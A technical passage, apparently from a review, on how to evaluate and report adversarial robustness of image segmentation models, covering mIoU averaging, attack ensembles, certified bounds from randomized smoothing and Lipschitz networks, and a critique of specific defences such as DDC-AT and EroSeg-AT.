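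Class-wise mIoU rarely has this problem on a full test set, where every class occurs somewhere, but a small subset may be missing a rare class.

### Size bias in the robust ConvNeXt models

Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 adversarially trained models with their ten-attack ensemble at 8/255. Two of these were UPerNets from Croce and colleagues with ConvNeXt backbones of different sizes, called tiny and small, trained only on images attacked with five PGD steps. These are the Halmosi team's results for both models and their undefended counterparts on the VOC validation set, in per cent. The table gives only clean scores for the undefended models, because the attacks reduced all of their scores to 0.00:

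| | Tiny, undefended (clean) | Tiny, robust (clean / attacked) | Small, undefended (clean) | Small, robust (clean / attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 93.1 | 92.8 / 71.8 | 93.8 | 93.1 / 70.6 |
| Pixel accuracy, background ignored | 88.2 | 86.4 / 53.0 | 90.1 | 88.5 / 55.5 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.5 | 72.1 / 32.8 | 75.4 | 73.5 / 32.7 |
| Class-wise mIoU, background ignored | 80.6 | 79.7 / 43.1 | 83.2 | 81.8 / 43.8 |
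| Image-wise mIoU | 73.3 | 74.1 / 13.2 | 77.1 | 75.1 / 12.9 |
| Image-wise mIoU, background ignored | 43.1 | 42.3 / 7.3 | 45.5 | 43.5 / 7.5 |

On clean images, the two averages agree to within two points. Under attack, the robust models keep a class-wise mIoU of about 33% but an image-wise mIoU of only 13%. Models that were trained with other methods and keep some robustness score higher image-wise than class-wise.

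Halmosi and colleagues found that, under attack, the histograms of single-image scores were very similar for the small ConvNeXt model and a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD-attacked images, with low scores on many images. Yet the class-wise score was 32.7% for the ConvNeXt model and 5.9% for the PSPNet. They suggest that the ConvNeXt models stay accurate on the largest objects at the expense of the small ones, a pattern they call size bias. In two example masks, the attacks completely erased several small birds but left much of a large one, especially on the tiny ConvNeXt model.

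The usual training loss makes this outcome likely. Cross-entropy averages over pixels, so misclassifying the whole 200-pixel bird raises the loss about as much as misclassifying 4% of the 5,000-pixel one. Weighting the loss by class doesn't correct this, because pixels of large and small birds get the same weight. Small objects are probably also easier to erase, because a network labels each pixel partly from its surroundings. All of a small bird's pixels are close to background, while those in the middle of a large bird are surrounded by more bird.

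However, size bias probably doesn't fully explain the 13%. The weakest of the ten attacks on the tiny robust model lowered pixel accuracy only from 92.75% to 92.37% and class-wise mIoU from 72.1% to 69.1%, but image-wise mIoU fell from 74.1% to 20.0%. It seems unlikely that small objects vanished from most images while accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Stray labels could produce such a drop if every wrongly predicted class adds a zero to the image's average. For example, an image with two classes and a 74% score would fall to 21% if a few pixels of five other classes appeared in its mask. Alternatively, the code may score clean and attacked images differently. The weakest attack on an adversarially trained DeepLabv3 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and image-wise mIoU by only 3.6. The evaluation code is public, so recomputing the score over the ground-truth classes alone could show how much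 of the gap comes from object size.

Evaluators can test for size bias more directly by grouping the objects by area and reporting the share of each group's pixels that remain correct under attack. They can also attack image-wise mIoU itself. The class-balanced bound of Croce and colleagues also holds for a single image, so the attack can divide each correct pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in that image. In image B, this gives a bird pixel 49 times the weight of a background pixel.

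### The background class

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set, so a model that labels every pixel "background" has higher pixel accuracy under attack than either robust ConvNeXt model. The all-background model's class-wise mIoU is under 4%, but its image-wise mIoU could be around 37%, because background is one of two classes in an image with a single kind of object. This may explain why models that mostly predict background score higher image-wise than class-wise.

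To separate the two effects, Halmosi and colleagues also computed every score on foreground pixels alone and left the background class out of the mean. This lowers the clean accuracy of the PSPNet trained on SegPGD-attacked images from 79.1% to 38.5% and its accuracy under attack from 46.2% to 9.1%, so most of its apparent robustness came from the background.

Under attack, ignoring the background lowers the ConvNeXt models' accuracy by 15 to 19 points but raises their class-wise mIoU by 10 to 11. The mIoU rises because the foreground score leaves out false alarms on background pixels, such as a boat predicted in an empty patch of sea. The image-wise foreground scores are harder to interpret. On clean images, the undefended tiny model labels 88% of foreground pixels correctly but has an image-wise score of only 43%. This would be consistent with an average that still counts "background" as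 a class with an IoU of zero when the model wrongly predicts it on a few object pixels.

Croce and colleagues argue for including the background in both training and attacks. Segmentation papers often exclude it, but an attacker has no reason to alter only the pixels of named objects, so a model needs to be robust at every pixel. Including the background in training barely changes the scores on the other classes. On ADE20K, an undefended UPerNet trained with 150 classes scored 80.4% accuracy and 43.8% mIoU, and one trained with background as a 151st class scored 80.2% and 43.8% on the same 150 classes. When the background was also scored, the second model's results fell to 75.5% and 41.1%. Reported accuracy can therefore differ by almost five points before any attack, depending on whether a paper scores 150 or 151 classes.

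A main score that includes the background, reported alongside the foreground result, covers both kinds of error. The attack should also target the same pixels that the score counts. In the ten-attack ensemble, the minimum-norm attacks excluded VOC background pixels, while the fixed-budget attacks included them. Scores over all pixels therefore understate what the minimum-norm attacks could do.

### The worst case over several attacks

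For pixel accuracy, keeping the most damaging attack on each image gives the exact worst case over several attacks, because correct pixels add up across images. The same method works for image-wise mIoU, because it averages one score per image.

Class-wise mIoU can't be split into separate per-image scores, because the effect of switching attacks on one image depends on the attacks chosen for all the others. With three attacks and the 1,449 VOC validation images, there are 3^1449, or about 10^691, combinations. This is why Croce and colleagues use a greedy search in SEA, making one change at a time that lowers mIoU.

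Suppose image A has 6,000 pixels of background, 3,000 of bird and 1,000 of boat, and image B has 7,000 of background and 3,000 of bird. Attack 1 makes the model label every bird pixel in both images as background. Attack 2 does the same to every boat pixel in A and 1,000 bird pixels in B.

| Attack used on A / on B | IoU: bird | IoU: boat | IoU: background | Class-wise mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
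| 1 / 1 | 0% | 100% | 68.4% | 56.1% | 70% |
| 2 / 2 | 83.3% | 0% | 86.7% | 56.7% | 90% |
| 1 / 2 | 33.3% | 100% | 76.5% | 69.9% | 80% |
| 2 / 1 | 50.0% | 0% | 76.5% | 42.2% | 80% |

The search runs as follows:

1. Compare the attacks on the whole set. Attack 1 leaves 56.1% and attack 2 leaves 56.7%, so start with attack 1 on both images.
2. Visit the images in random order, say A first. Switching A to attack 2 lowers mIoU to 42.2%, so keep the switch.
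3. Try attack 2 on B. This would raise mIoU to 56.7%, so leave B with attack 1.
4. Go through the images again. No single switch lowers mIoU any further, so stop at 42.2%.

Choosing the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image would have missed this result. Attack 1 has the lower single-image score on both A (55.6% against 61.9%) and B (35.0% against 77.1%), so that rule picks it for both and gives 56.1%. The boat in A affects the class-wise mIoU more than the bird does because no other image contains a boat. Halmosi and colleagues use the single-image rule for both of their mIoU scores. The rule is exact for the image-wise score, but a greedy search over the same masks might lower their class-wise results.

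The search can still stop at a combination that can be improved only by changing two images at once. Evaluators can repeat it with different random orders and keep the lowest result, since each repeat takes almost no compute. The lowest accuracy and the lowest mIoU usually come from different selections, as they do here, so there may be no single set of attacked images that produces both of an ensemble's published scores.

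### Why published numbers are hard to compare

Papers that use the same dataset, limit and class-wise formula may still prepare or score the images differently:

- **Resizing.** Halmosi and colleagues halve the width and height of Cityscapes images. For VOC, their main text scales the longer side to 512 pixels, but their supplement gives the shorter side.
- **Cropping.** Croce and colleagues resize VOC images to 512 × 512, then attack and score a central crop of 473 × 473. The crop leaves out about 15% of the pixels, all at the edges.
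- **Overlapping tiles.** Xu and Gu and their colleagues attack overlapping crops and average the predictions where the crops overlap. This works like a small ensemble and improves the masks. If each crop has its own perturbation, the final mask also doesn't correspond to any single attacked image.
- **Mirroring.** On clean images only, the same two groups also run the model on a mirrored copy and average both predictions. This raises the clean score and widens the apparent drop under attack.
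- **Void pixels.** Cityscapes evaluations leave out pixels marked "void", whereas VOC evaluations of these models count "background" as a normal class.
- **Subsets.** When comparing their attacks with ALMAProx, Croce and colleagues used 160 random VOC images. At 32/255, ALMAProx failed to make 99% of pixels wrong on 77% of the images, and APGD failed on none. A sample of 160 is enough to establish a gap that large, but not to rank two models by class-wise mIoU, since it has only about eight images per object class if each image shows one.

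These choices can change the score substantially even without an attack. Croce and colleagues report 76.0% clean mIoU on VOC for the DDC-AT PSPNet, while Halmosi and colleagues report 67.5%. Halmosi and colleagues could reproduce earlier published values when they adopted the original procedures. The protocol mattered less for the robust ConvNeXt models. Croce and colleagues report 34.6% and 36.4% attacked mIoU for what appear to be the same tiny and small models, two to four points above the results in the table, although the attacks also differed.

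Some papers report a ratio in place of the absolute score. Bär and colleagues define it as

Q = mIoU on attacked images / mIoU on clean images

and plot it against epsilon for ICNet, whose clean mIoU on Cityscapes is 67.3%. A Q of 0.5 for that model means an attacked mIoU of 33.6%, which a reader can work out only if the paper gives the clean score.

The ratio also favours models that perform poorly on clean images. Under image-wise averaging, the PSPNet trained on SegPGD-attacked images falls from 36.1% to 13.3%, so Q is 0.37. The tiny ConvNeXt model falls from 74.1% to 13.2%, so Q is 0.18. The PSPNet looks twice as robust by this measure, even though the two models score about the same under attack and the ConvNeXt model scores twice as high on clean images. A model that always predicts "background" has a perfect Q of 1. Mirrored averaging on clean images artificially lowers the ratio,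 because it raises only the denominator.

### A minimal reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for the tiny robust ConvNeXt model, using the evaluation by Croce and colleagues.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and training | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T backbone, five-step PGD at 4/255, attacked images only |
| Dataset and number of images | VOC validation set, all 1,449 images |
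| Resizing, cropping, tiling and test-time averaging, for clean and attacked images | Resized to 512 × 512, central crop of 473 × 473 |
| Classes and ignored pixels | 21 classes, including background |
| Norm and limit, with scale | L-infinity, 8/255 |
| Attacks: loss, optimiser, step size, iterations, start | Masked cross-entropy, class-balanced masked cross-entropy and JS; APGD with adaptive steps and radius reduction; 300 iterations each; random start |
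| Selection across attacks | Per image for accuracy, greedy search for mIoU |
| Pixel accuracy, clean / attacked | 92.7% / 71.7% |
| Class-wise mIoU, clean / attacked | 75.2% / 34.6% |
| Variation over random seeds | Standard deviation of 0.3 points for attacked accuracy and 0.1 for attacked mIoU, three seeds |
| Image-wise mIoU, clean / attacked, with the rule for absent classes | Not reported |
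| Distribution of single-image mIoU under attack | Not reported |

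## Judging a defence's reported lower bound

The mIoU measured under an attack is only an upper bound on a model's worst-case mIoU, because the attack finds one perturbation per image and the worst perturbation within the limit does at least as much damage. Xu and colleagues were therefore wrong to call the mIoU that their models kept after many BIM iterations a "lower bound". A lower bound requires a proof that covers every perturbation within the limit.

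### Which way the inequality points

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define the worst-case performance of a model f on an image x with ground truth y as

h_ε(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of h(f(x + δ), y)

where h is a score such as pixel accuracy. Computing this minimum exactly is infeasible in practice. If an attack returns the perturbation δ_a, and a certificate guarantees a score of at least c, then

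c ≤ h_ε(x) ≤ h(f(x + δ_a), y)

The same holds for class-wise mIoU, where the minimum is taken over all choices of one perturbation per image. The distance found by a minimum-norm attack is an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, and a certified radius is a lower bound.

A low score under attack shows that a model is not robust, provided that the attack stayed within its limit. A high score could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. If one defence scores 34% under attack and another scores 28%, their true worst-case scores could still be in the opposite order. To prove the ranking, an evaluator would need a certified score for the first defence that exceeds the attacked score of the second. Most evaluators lack one, so they run the same strong attacks on both models and treat the ranking as provisional.

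The plateau that Xu and colleagues called a lower bound shows at most how far BIM gets with one loss and one step size, and the longer runs by Gu and colleagues cast doubt even on that. Halmosi and colleagues correctly call the results of their own ten attacks upper bounds.

### What later attacks left of DDC-AT

Successive evaluations of the DDC-AT PSPNet for VOC have lowered the upper bound from about a third to zero:

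| Evaluation | Attack | Limit (grey levels) | mIoU left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | BIM, 6 iterations | 7.65 | 33.8 |
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 100 iterations | 7.65 | 10.5 |
| Croce and colleagues | CosPGD, 300 iterations | 2 / 4 / 8 | 3.9 / 3.5 / 3.2 |
| Croce and colleagues | SegPGD, 300 iterations | 2 / 4 / 8 | 2.2 / 1.6 / 1.3 |
| Croce and colleagues | SEA | 2 / 4 / 8 | 0.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
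| Halmosi and colleagues | Ten attacks | 8 | 0.0 |
| Matyasko and colleagues | Six losses, 300 iterations each | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1 | 33.1–36.8 / 10.3–18.0 / 1.1–8.3 |

Croce and colleagues credit the 2022 SegPGD paper with showing that DDC-AT is not robust at 8/255, but say that SegPGD still indicates robustness at 2/255, where SEA finds none. Their own figures hardly support the second claim, since 300 iterations of SegPGD left only 2.2% mIoU at 2/255. SEA was more useful here for showing that even this small remainder was due to the weakness of the earlier attacks. It lowered the score further even though CosPGD's score had seemed to level off, falling by only 0.7 points when the perturbation limit quadrupled.

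Halmosi and colleagues tested all four published DDC-AT models, one for each pairing of PSPNet or DeepLabv3 with VOC or Cityscapes. No model kept more than 0.04% pixel accuracy or mIoU under any averaging method they used. The standard adversarially trained models from the 2021 DDC-AT paper kept at most 0.51%.

The 2026 results show how small a perturbation is enough. At a limit of a quarter of a grey level, attacks using the six losses reduce the model's mIoU to between 33% and 37%. The run with SegPGD's loss leaves 33.8%, the same score that Xu and colleagues reported at a limit about 30 times larger. The exact match is a coincidence, and the two evaluations used different protocols. The 2021 evaluation averaged predictions over overlapping crops, while Matyasko and colleagues scored one central crop. The model's clean mIoU was similar in both, at 76.0% in 2021 and 76.9% in 2026, so the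 protocols can't account for much of the thirtyfold difference in the limit.

DDC-AT has some effect. On VOC, the strongest single attack reduces an undefended PSPNet to 12.9% at 0.25/255 and 1.5% at 0.5/255. DDC-AT has similar scores at twice those limits, 10.3% at 0.5/255 and 1.1% at 1/255. On Cityscapes, the gain is somewhat more than a factor of two. These results roughly agree with the minimum-norm results of Rony and colleagues, whose median distances for DDC-AT were two to three times those for ordinary models.

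An undefended model with a different architecture can be about as robust as a defended one. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, an undefended UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone kept 39.6%, 10.1% and 0.8% at the same three limits under the strongest single attack. The DDC-AT PSPNet kept 33.1%, 10.3% and 1.1% in the 2026 comparison. Both evaluations score a central crop of VOC images and use 300 iterations, but their losses differ.

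### Training only on attacked images

Some models do keep part of their score under the same ensembles. One ingredient is the composition of the training batches. DDC-AT, the standard training of Xu and colleagues, and SegPGD training all fill half of each batch with clean images. Halmosi and colleagues retrained the last two methods with attacked images only, and ran their ten attacks at 8/255. These are the class-wise mIoU scores of PSPNet, clean / attacked, in per cent:

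| Training attack | Attacked share of each batch | VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 68.9 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 50% | 66.7 / 0.1 | 61.9 / 0.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 100% | 24.3 / 5.4 | 32.7 / 16.4 |
| SegPGD | 50% | 51.6 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD | 100% | 23.3 / 5.9 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

On VOC, removing the clean images cuts clean mIoU by more than half, and mIoU under attack is still below 6%. The trade-off is better on Cityscapes, but a model that scores 31% on clean street scenes is of little practical use.

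Gu and colleagues reported 17.0% for their seven-step model on VOC at 8/255, after 100 iterations of SegPGD, but never released the weights. The retrained version, in the half-attacked SegPGD row, fell to almost zero. However, its clean score was 51.6%, compared with 74.5% for the original, and the difference in protocol probably does not explain a gap that large. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the training recipe than against the original model.

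Longer training can reduce how much a defence lowers the score on clean images. Halmosi and Jelasity trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes images attacked with three-step PGD and used the model from epoch 487. It scored 42.5% on clean images and 10.1% under the worst of five attacks on each image. Another model, trained for 469 epochs against attacks on both its output and its backbone features, scored 54.9% and 9.6%. Ordinary models scored 74.6% and 0.4% in the same tests.

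### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues found a way to adversarially train segmentation models with less computation. Segmentation models normally start from a backbone trained to classify clean ImageNet images. Their method, PIR-AT, starts from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and adds a decoder with random weights. They then apply ordinary adversarial training, using PGD with a cross-entropy loss and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

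The table shows how the starting point, the number of attack steps and the length of training affect the robustness of a UPerNet with the smallest ConvNeXt backbone on VOC. The cost column is the number of epochs multiplied by k + 1, where k is the number of attack steps. The scores are mIoU under SEA, in per cent.

| Backbone at the start | Steps | Epochs | Gradient computations per image | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
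|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |

(Another table in the same paper prints a clean score of 75.9% for the model in the fifth row. Matyasko and colleagues also measured 75.2%.)

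Using the robust backbone gives about the same result as six times as much training. This saves training only if someone else has already trained the ImageNet classifier. Several are public, so this is often the case.

A high clean score in a defence paper does not show that the model is robust. Two-step training from an ordinary backbone (first row) gives the best clean score in the table but no robustness. DDC-AT also had no robustness, and its clean score was within a point of the undefended model's.

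The upper bound of 34.6% at 8/255 has held up fairly well, as the ten-attack ensemble's result was within two points of it. The method also works on the architecture that DDC-AT used. A PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone keeps 47.7% at 4/255 and 11.2% at 8/255, where the DDC-AT version has 0.0%. However, its clean mIoU is 68.9%, seven points below DDC-AT's.

These models remain weak. The UPerNet performs very poorly at 12/255. On ADE20K, the corresponding model falls from 31.7% to 4.9% at 8/255. The image-wise score on VOC is only 13%, partly because small objects disappear from the predictions under attack.

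### Certificates from noisy copies

None of these models comes with a guarantee. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, give one for a modified model, which labels each pixel by a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Their algorithm, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. Make n₀ copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and run the network on all of them. Note the most frequent class at every pixel.
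2. Make n new noisy copies and count how often that class appears at the same pixel. Reusing the first copies would bias the count, because the class was the most frequent one in that sample.
3. At every pixel, test statistically whether the class would win more than a share τ of the votes if the sampling went on forever. The threshold τ is at least one half.
4. Tighten the tests to allow for the number of pixels.
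5. Output the class where the test succeeds, and abstain everywhere else.

The guarantee for the pixels that keep a label covers every perturbation whose L2 length is at most

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale and τ = 0.75, for example, R is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17, which is 43 grey levels.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly shifted image have heavily overlapping distributions. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, a class that had a share p of the votes keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a shift of length 0.1 can cut a share of 75% to 61% at worst, and the share stays above one half up to length R. The share may still drop below τ, so the model could abstain on the attacked image, but it can't predict a different class there, apart from sampling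 errors.

Abstention keeps one unstable pixel from determining the result for the whole image. If a method certified the whole mask as a single label, it would almost never get the same mask twice under noise. If it certified each pixel separately and reported the smallest radius, the pixel with that radius would limit the result for all the others. SegCertify tends to abstain where several classes meet.

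Step 4 is necessary because a full-size Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels. If each test had a 0.1% chance of certifying a pixel wrongly, an image could contain about 2,100 false certificates on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. If the true share at a pixel is only τ = 0.75, all n noisy copies agree with probability 0.75ⁿ. So even when all the copies agree, a single test at the 0.1% level needs 25 of them, and the corrected test needs 75. Pixels where the copies sometimes disagree need many more. Step-down procedures, which SegCertify can use, are slightly less strict because they relax the threshold after each successful test.

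Fischer, Baader and Vechev report up to 88% certified pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 0.6 on Cityscapes. On Pascal Context, a dataset of more varied scenes, the figures are 55% and 0.2.

Readers need to know how a certified mIoU treats abstentions. Suppose a street scene has 6,000 road, 3,800 building and 200 person pixels, and a method certifies the correct label for 5,700, 3,600 and 100 of them and abstains on the other 600. Measured only on the certified pixels, mIoU is 100%. If the abstentions count as missed but never as false alarms, it is 79.9%. If an attacker may give those 600 pixels any wrong label, mIoU can fall to about 67%, mainly because most of the uncertified road and building pixels can be mislabelled as person. Only the last figure is a lower bound on the mIoU of a model that must label every pixel.

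### Fewer abstentions, or no sampling

Later work tries to reduce abstentions or computation. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) keeps the sampling and the L2 guarantee, but can certify an unstable pixel at a coarser level, such as "vehicle" when the prediction switches between car and truck. Another variant, localised smoothing, relies on distant parts of an image often having little influence on a pixel. Massena and colleagues report that it takes 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image and uses 153,600 noisy copies, about 15 times as many as SegCertify.

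Their own method needs no noise. They build a network whose output can't change by more than L times the L2 length of the input perturbation. Such a network is called L-Lipschitz. At a correctly labelled pixel, the certified radius is

R_i = (highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L)

An attacker who wants to flip several pixels has to divide the permitted output change among them, and the squared radii of the flipped pixels can't add up to more than ε². The certificate therefore adds up the squared radii, smallest first, to count how many pixels could flip within this limit. Suppose four correct pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.6, and ε is 0.5. The first two squares add up to 0.25, which reaches the limit, so at least half of the pixels must stay correct. Judging each pixel separately would guarantee only the one with radius 0.6.

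This bound is pessimistic, because it includes output changes that no input within the limit could produce. But computing it requires only a sort after the normal prediction. Massena and colleagues certify a 1024 × 1024 image in under 0.1 seconds, and report that their method is about 600 times as fast as randomised smoothing, with comparable certificates. However, the method requires a restricted architecture, so it doesn't work on an existing PSPNet. Exact formal verification would suit existing networks better in principle, but it doesn't scale. The leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

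### Why a certified score and an attacked score don't compare

A certified mIoU of 60% on Cityscapes and an attacked mIoU of 20% at 8/255 describe different threats. A full-size Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values. Changing each by 8 grey levels gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 78.7 on the 0–1 scale, more than 460 times the radius of 0.17 in the smoothing example. A perturbation of length 0.17 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 0.017 grey levels. An L2 certificate of that size therefore guarantees almost nothing about L-infinity attacks at 8/255, though it does cover some perturbations outside the L-infinity limit, such as a change of 40 grey levels in a single value.

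The two scores also usually belong to different models. The smoothing certificate holds for the vote over noisy copies, while the underlying network may be as fragile as any other. Certificates from sampling also hold only with a stated probability. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), which compares another probabilistic method with smoothing on Cityscapes, warns that even these two methods formulate their guarantees slightly differently.

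A fair comparison of certified and attacked scores uses the same model and the same norm. An evaluator can run an L2 attack on the smoothed or Lipschitz model at exactly the certified radius, and apply the same abstention rule to both scores. The true worst-case score then lies between the two, and the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty.

### Five checks on an attacked score

Most defences have no certificate, so the reader has to judge whether the attack was good enough. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

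An attack should bring the score close to zero as epsilon grows. When epsilon is 127.5 grey levels, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The model must then give every image the same mask, so its mIoU on VOC is only a few per cent. An attack that leaves the mIoU much higher at this epsilon has failed, whatever the model. If the attack passes this test, the gradients are not useless, but they may still be partly misleading.

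**Does the score stay about the same with more iterations, other losses and restarts?** If doubling the iterations or changing the loss lowers the score noticeably, the first attack was too weak. Similar scores across restarts alone are little evidence that the attack was strong enough.

If a transfer attack beats the white-box attack, as in the two-step column for DDC-AT, the white-box attack is missing stronger perturbations. Comparing the two attacks image by image is best, because the white-box attack can fail on some images even when its average is good.

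The transfer attack must be strong. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hide all but a few random rectangles of the image at each step, so that the perturbation relies less on the context that one particular network uses. They made adversarial images on an FCN, with a limit of 8/255, and tested them on an undefended DeepLabV3+ with a clean mIoU of 75.6% on VOC. PGD images reduced the mIoU to 37.7%, and SegTrans images reduced it to 13.0%. Part of the gain may come from larger perturbations. The paper's image quality figures imply a typical change of about 7.5 grey levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD, which is less than half of the 8 allowed. An evaluator who transfers PGD images should first check that they use the full limit.

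This check matters particularly for SEA, which has no black-box attack. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for image classifiers, includes one to catch defences that mask their gradients. Croce and colleagues consider an efficient black-box attack for segmentation a separate research problem and leave it to future work. They say gradient masking is usually not an issue after adversarial training. DDC-AT may be an exception, but SEA still broke it.

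**Did the evaluators adapt the attack to the defence?** An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how the defence works to target the part the defence relies on. If a defence cleans the image with a denoiser before segmentation, the attack should compute gradients through the denoiser as well. Croce and colleagues note that such defences for segmentation were tested only with small attack budgets, and that similar defences for classifiers had already failed under stronger evaluations. If a defence uses a detector to reject suspicious images, the attack should try to fool the detector and the segmentation model together.

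Halmosi and Jelasity found a stronger attack than PGD against DDC-AT by bypassing the network's output. Their attack pushes the backbone's features towards a random vector, using the cosine of the angle between them as the measure. It uses neither the ground truth nor the part of the network that produces the mask. After 120 iterations on Cityscapes, it left DDC-AT with 10.9% mIoU, while PGD, which uses the labels, left 14.3%. On a PSPNet trained only on attacked images, PGD was the stronger attack, as is usual, leaving 11.3% mIoU compared with 35.1% for the feature attack. Combining the feature term with cross-entropy, as described earlier, reduced DDC-AT's mIoU almost to zero.

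**Was the attack stronger than the one used in training?** Adversarial training protects a model best against the attack used in training. Halmosi and Jelasity trained one PSPNet with two steps of their combined attack. At 120 iterations, that attack reduced its mIoU to 9.9% and ordinary PGD reduced it to 6.4%. A test should therefore use far more iterations than the training did and at least one different loss. DDC-AT used three BIM steps in training, and its main table reports attacks of at most six steps, with the same loss and step size. PIR-AT used five steps in training with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and its evaluation used 900 iterations, three other losses and limits up to 12/255.

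### The checks applied to a defence from 2026

EroSeg-AT, from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, trains segmentation models on images from the EroSeg attack. Song and colleagues, who developed it, argue that training needs attacks that expose a model's weak points fully. They compare it with training on PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, for two architectures, two datasets, and three or seven attack steps. EroSeg-AT has the highest mIoU in every one of these settings, both on clean images and under all three test attacks at 8/255. These are the results for seven-step training, in per cent:

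| Model | EroSeg-AT, clean | EroSeg-AT, PGD, n = 10 | EroSeg-AT, PGD, n = 20 | Best other training, PGD, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, VOC | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 26.0 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 50.9 | 33.1 | 25.4 | 24.6 |
| PSPNet, VOC | 63.3 | 32.7 | 21.9 | 20.1 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 51.6 | 31.6 | 21.4 | 20.9 |

The consistency is the best argument for the method. The method's clean scores are also two to seven points higher than those of seven-step PGD training, so the extra robustness doesn't reduce ordinary performance. The paper compares training attacks under equal conditions and doesn't call any score a lower bound.

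The leads are small, ranging from 0.5 to 1.8 points across all eight settings at 20 iterations. The paper gives only one score per setting, so it does not show how much scores vary between training runs. It highlights an average of 34.0% for seven-step EroSeg-AT against 31.5% for the four rivals together, but the best rival, RP-PGD, averages 32.7%.

The scores either fail most of the checks for estimates of robustness at 8/255 or were not put through them. The paper tests the trained models at only one perturbation limit. Doubling the iterations from 10 to 20 lowers mIoU by 8 to 13 points in every setting, many times the lead over the best rival, so the attack was far from converged at 10. The third test attack, Carlini-Wagner, leaves scores between 38% and 55%, well above those under PGD, so it does not lower the worst-case score. The paper reports no transfer attacks on the trained models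 and no ensemble attack such as SEA. It also doesn't test them with EroSeg, which it presents as stronger than PGD, although an attack that a model has trained on may not be the best test of it.

The step size may also be a problem. The paper lists α = 0.001 without defining it, but in this literature α usually means the step size on the 0–1 scale. If the PGD tests used that value and started from the clean image, 10 iterations could change a colour value by at most 2.55 grey levels and 20 iterations by 5.1, so neither attack could reach the limit of 8. The steep fall between the two columns would then be partly due to the larger perturbation. Three training steps of that size would reach only 0.77 grey levels. Checking the code or asking the authors could quickly confirm the step size.

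EroSeg-AT's training objective is another reason for caution. It adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, which resembles the half-clean batches used to train the models that collapsed under the ten attacks. The methods differ, and EroSeg-AT may be more robust. But its PSPNet for VOC scores 21.9% after 20 iterations of PGD, close to the 19.0% that DDC-AT scored after the same number in tests by Gu and colleagues. SEA later reduced DDC-AT's score to zero.

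On this evidence, training with EroSeg protects slightly better against short PGD runs than training with rival attacks, and 26.6% is a loose upper bound on the robustness of its best VOC model. Running SEA and the feature attack on a few dozen images, at perturbation sizes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, would show whether that model's robustness is closer to DDC-AT's or PIR-AT's.
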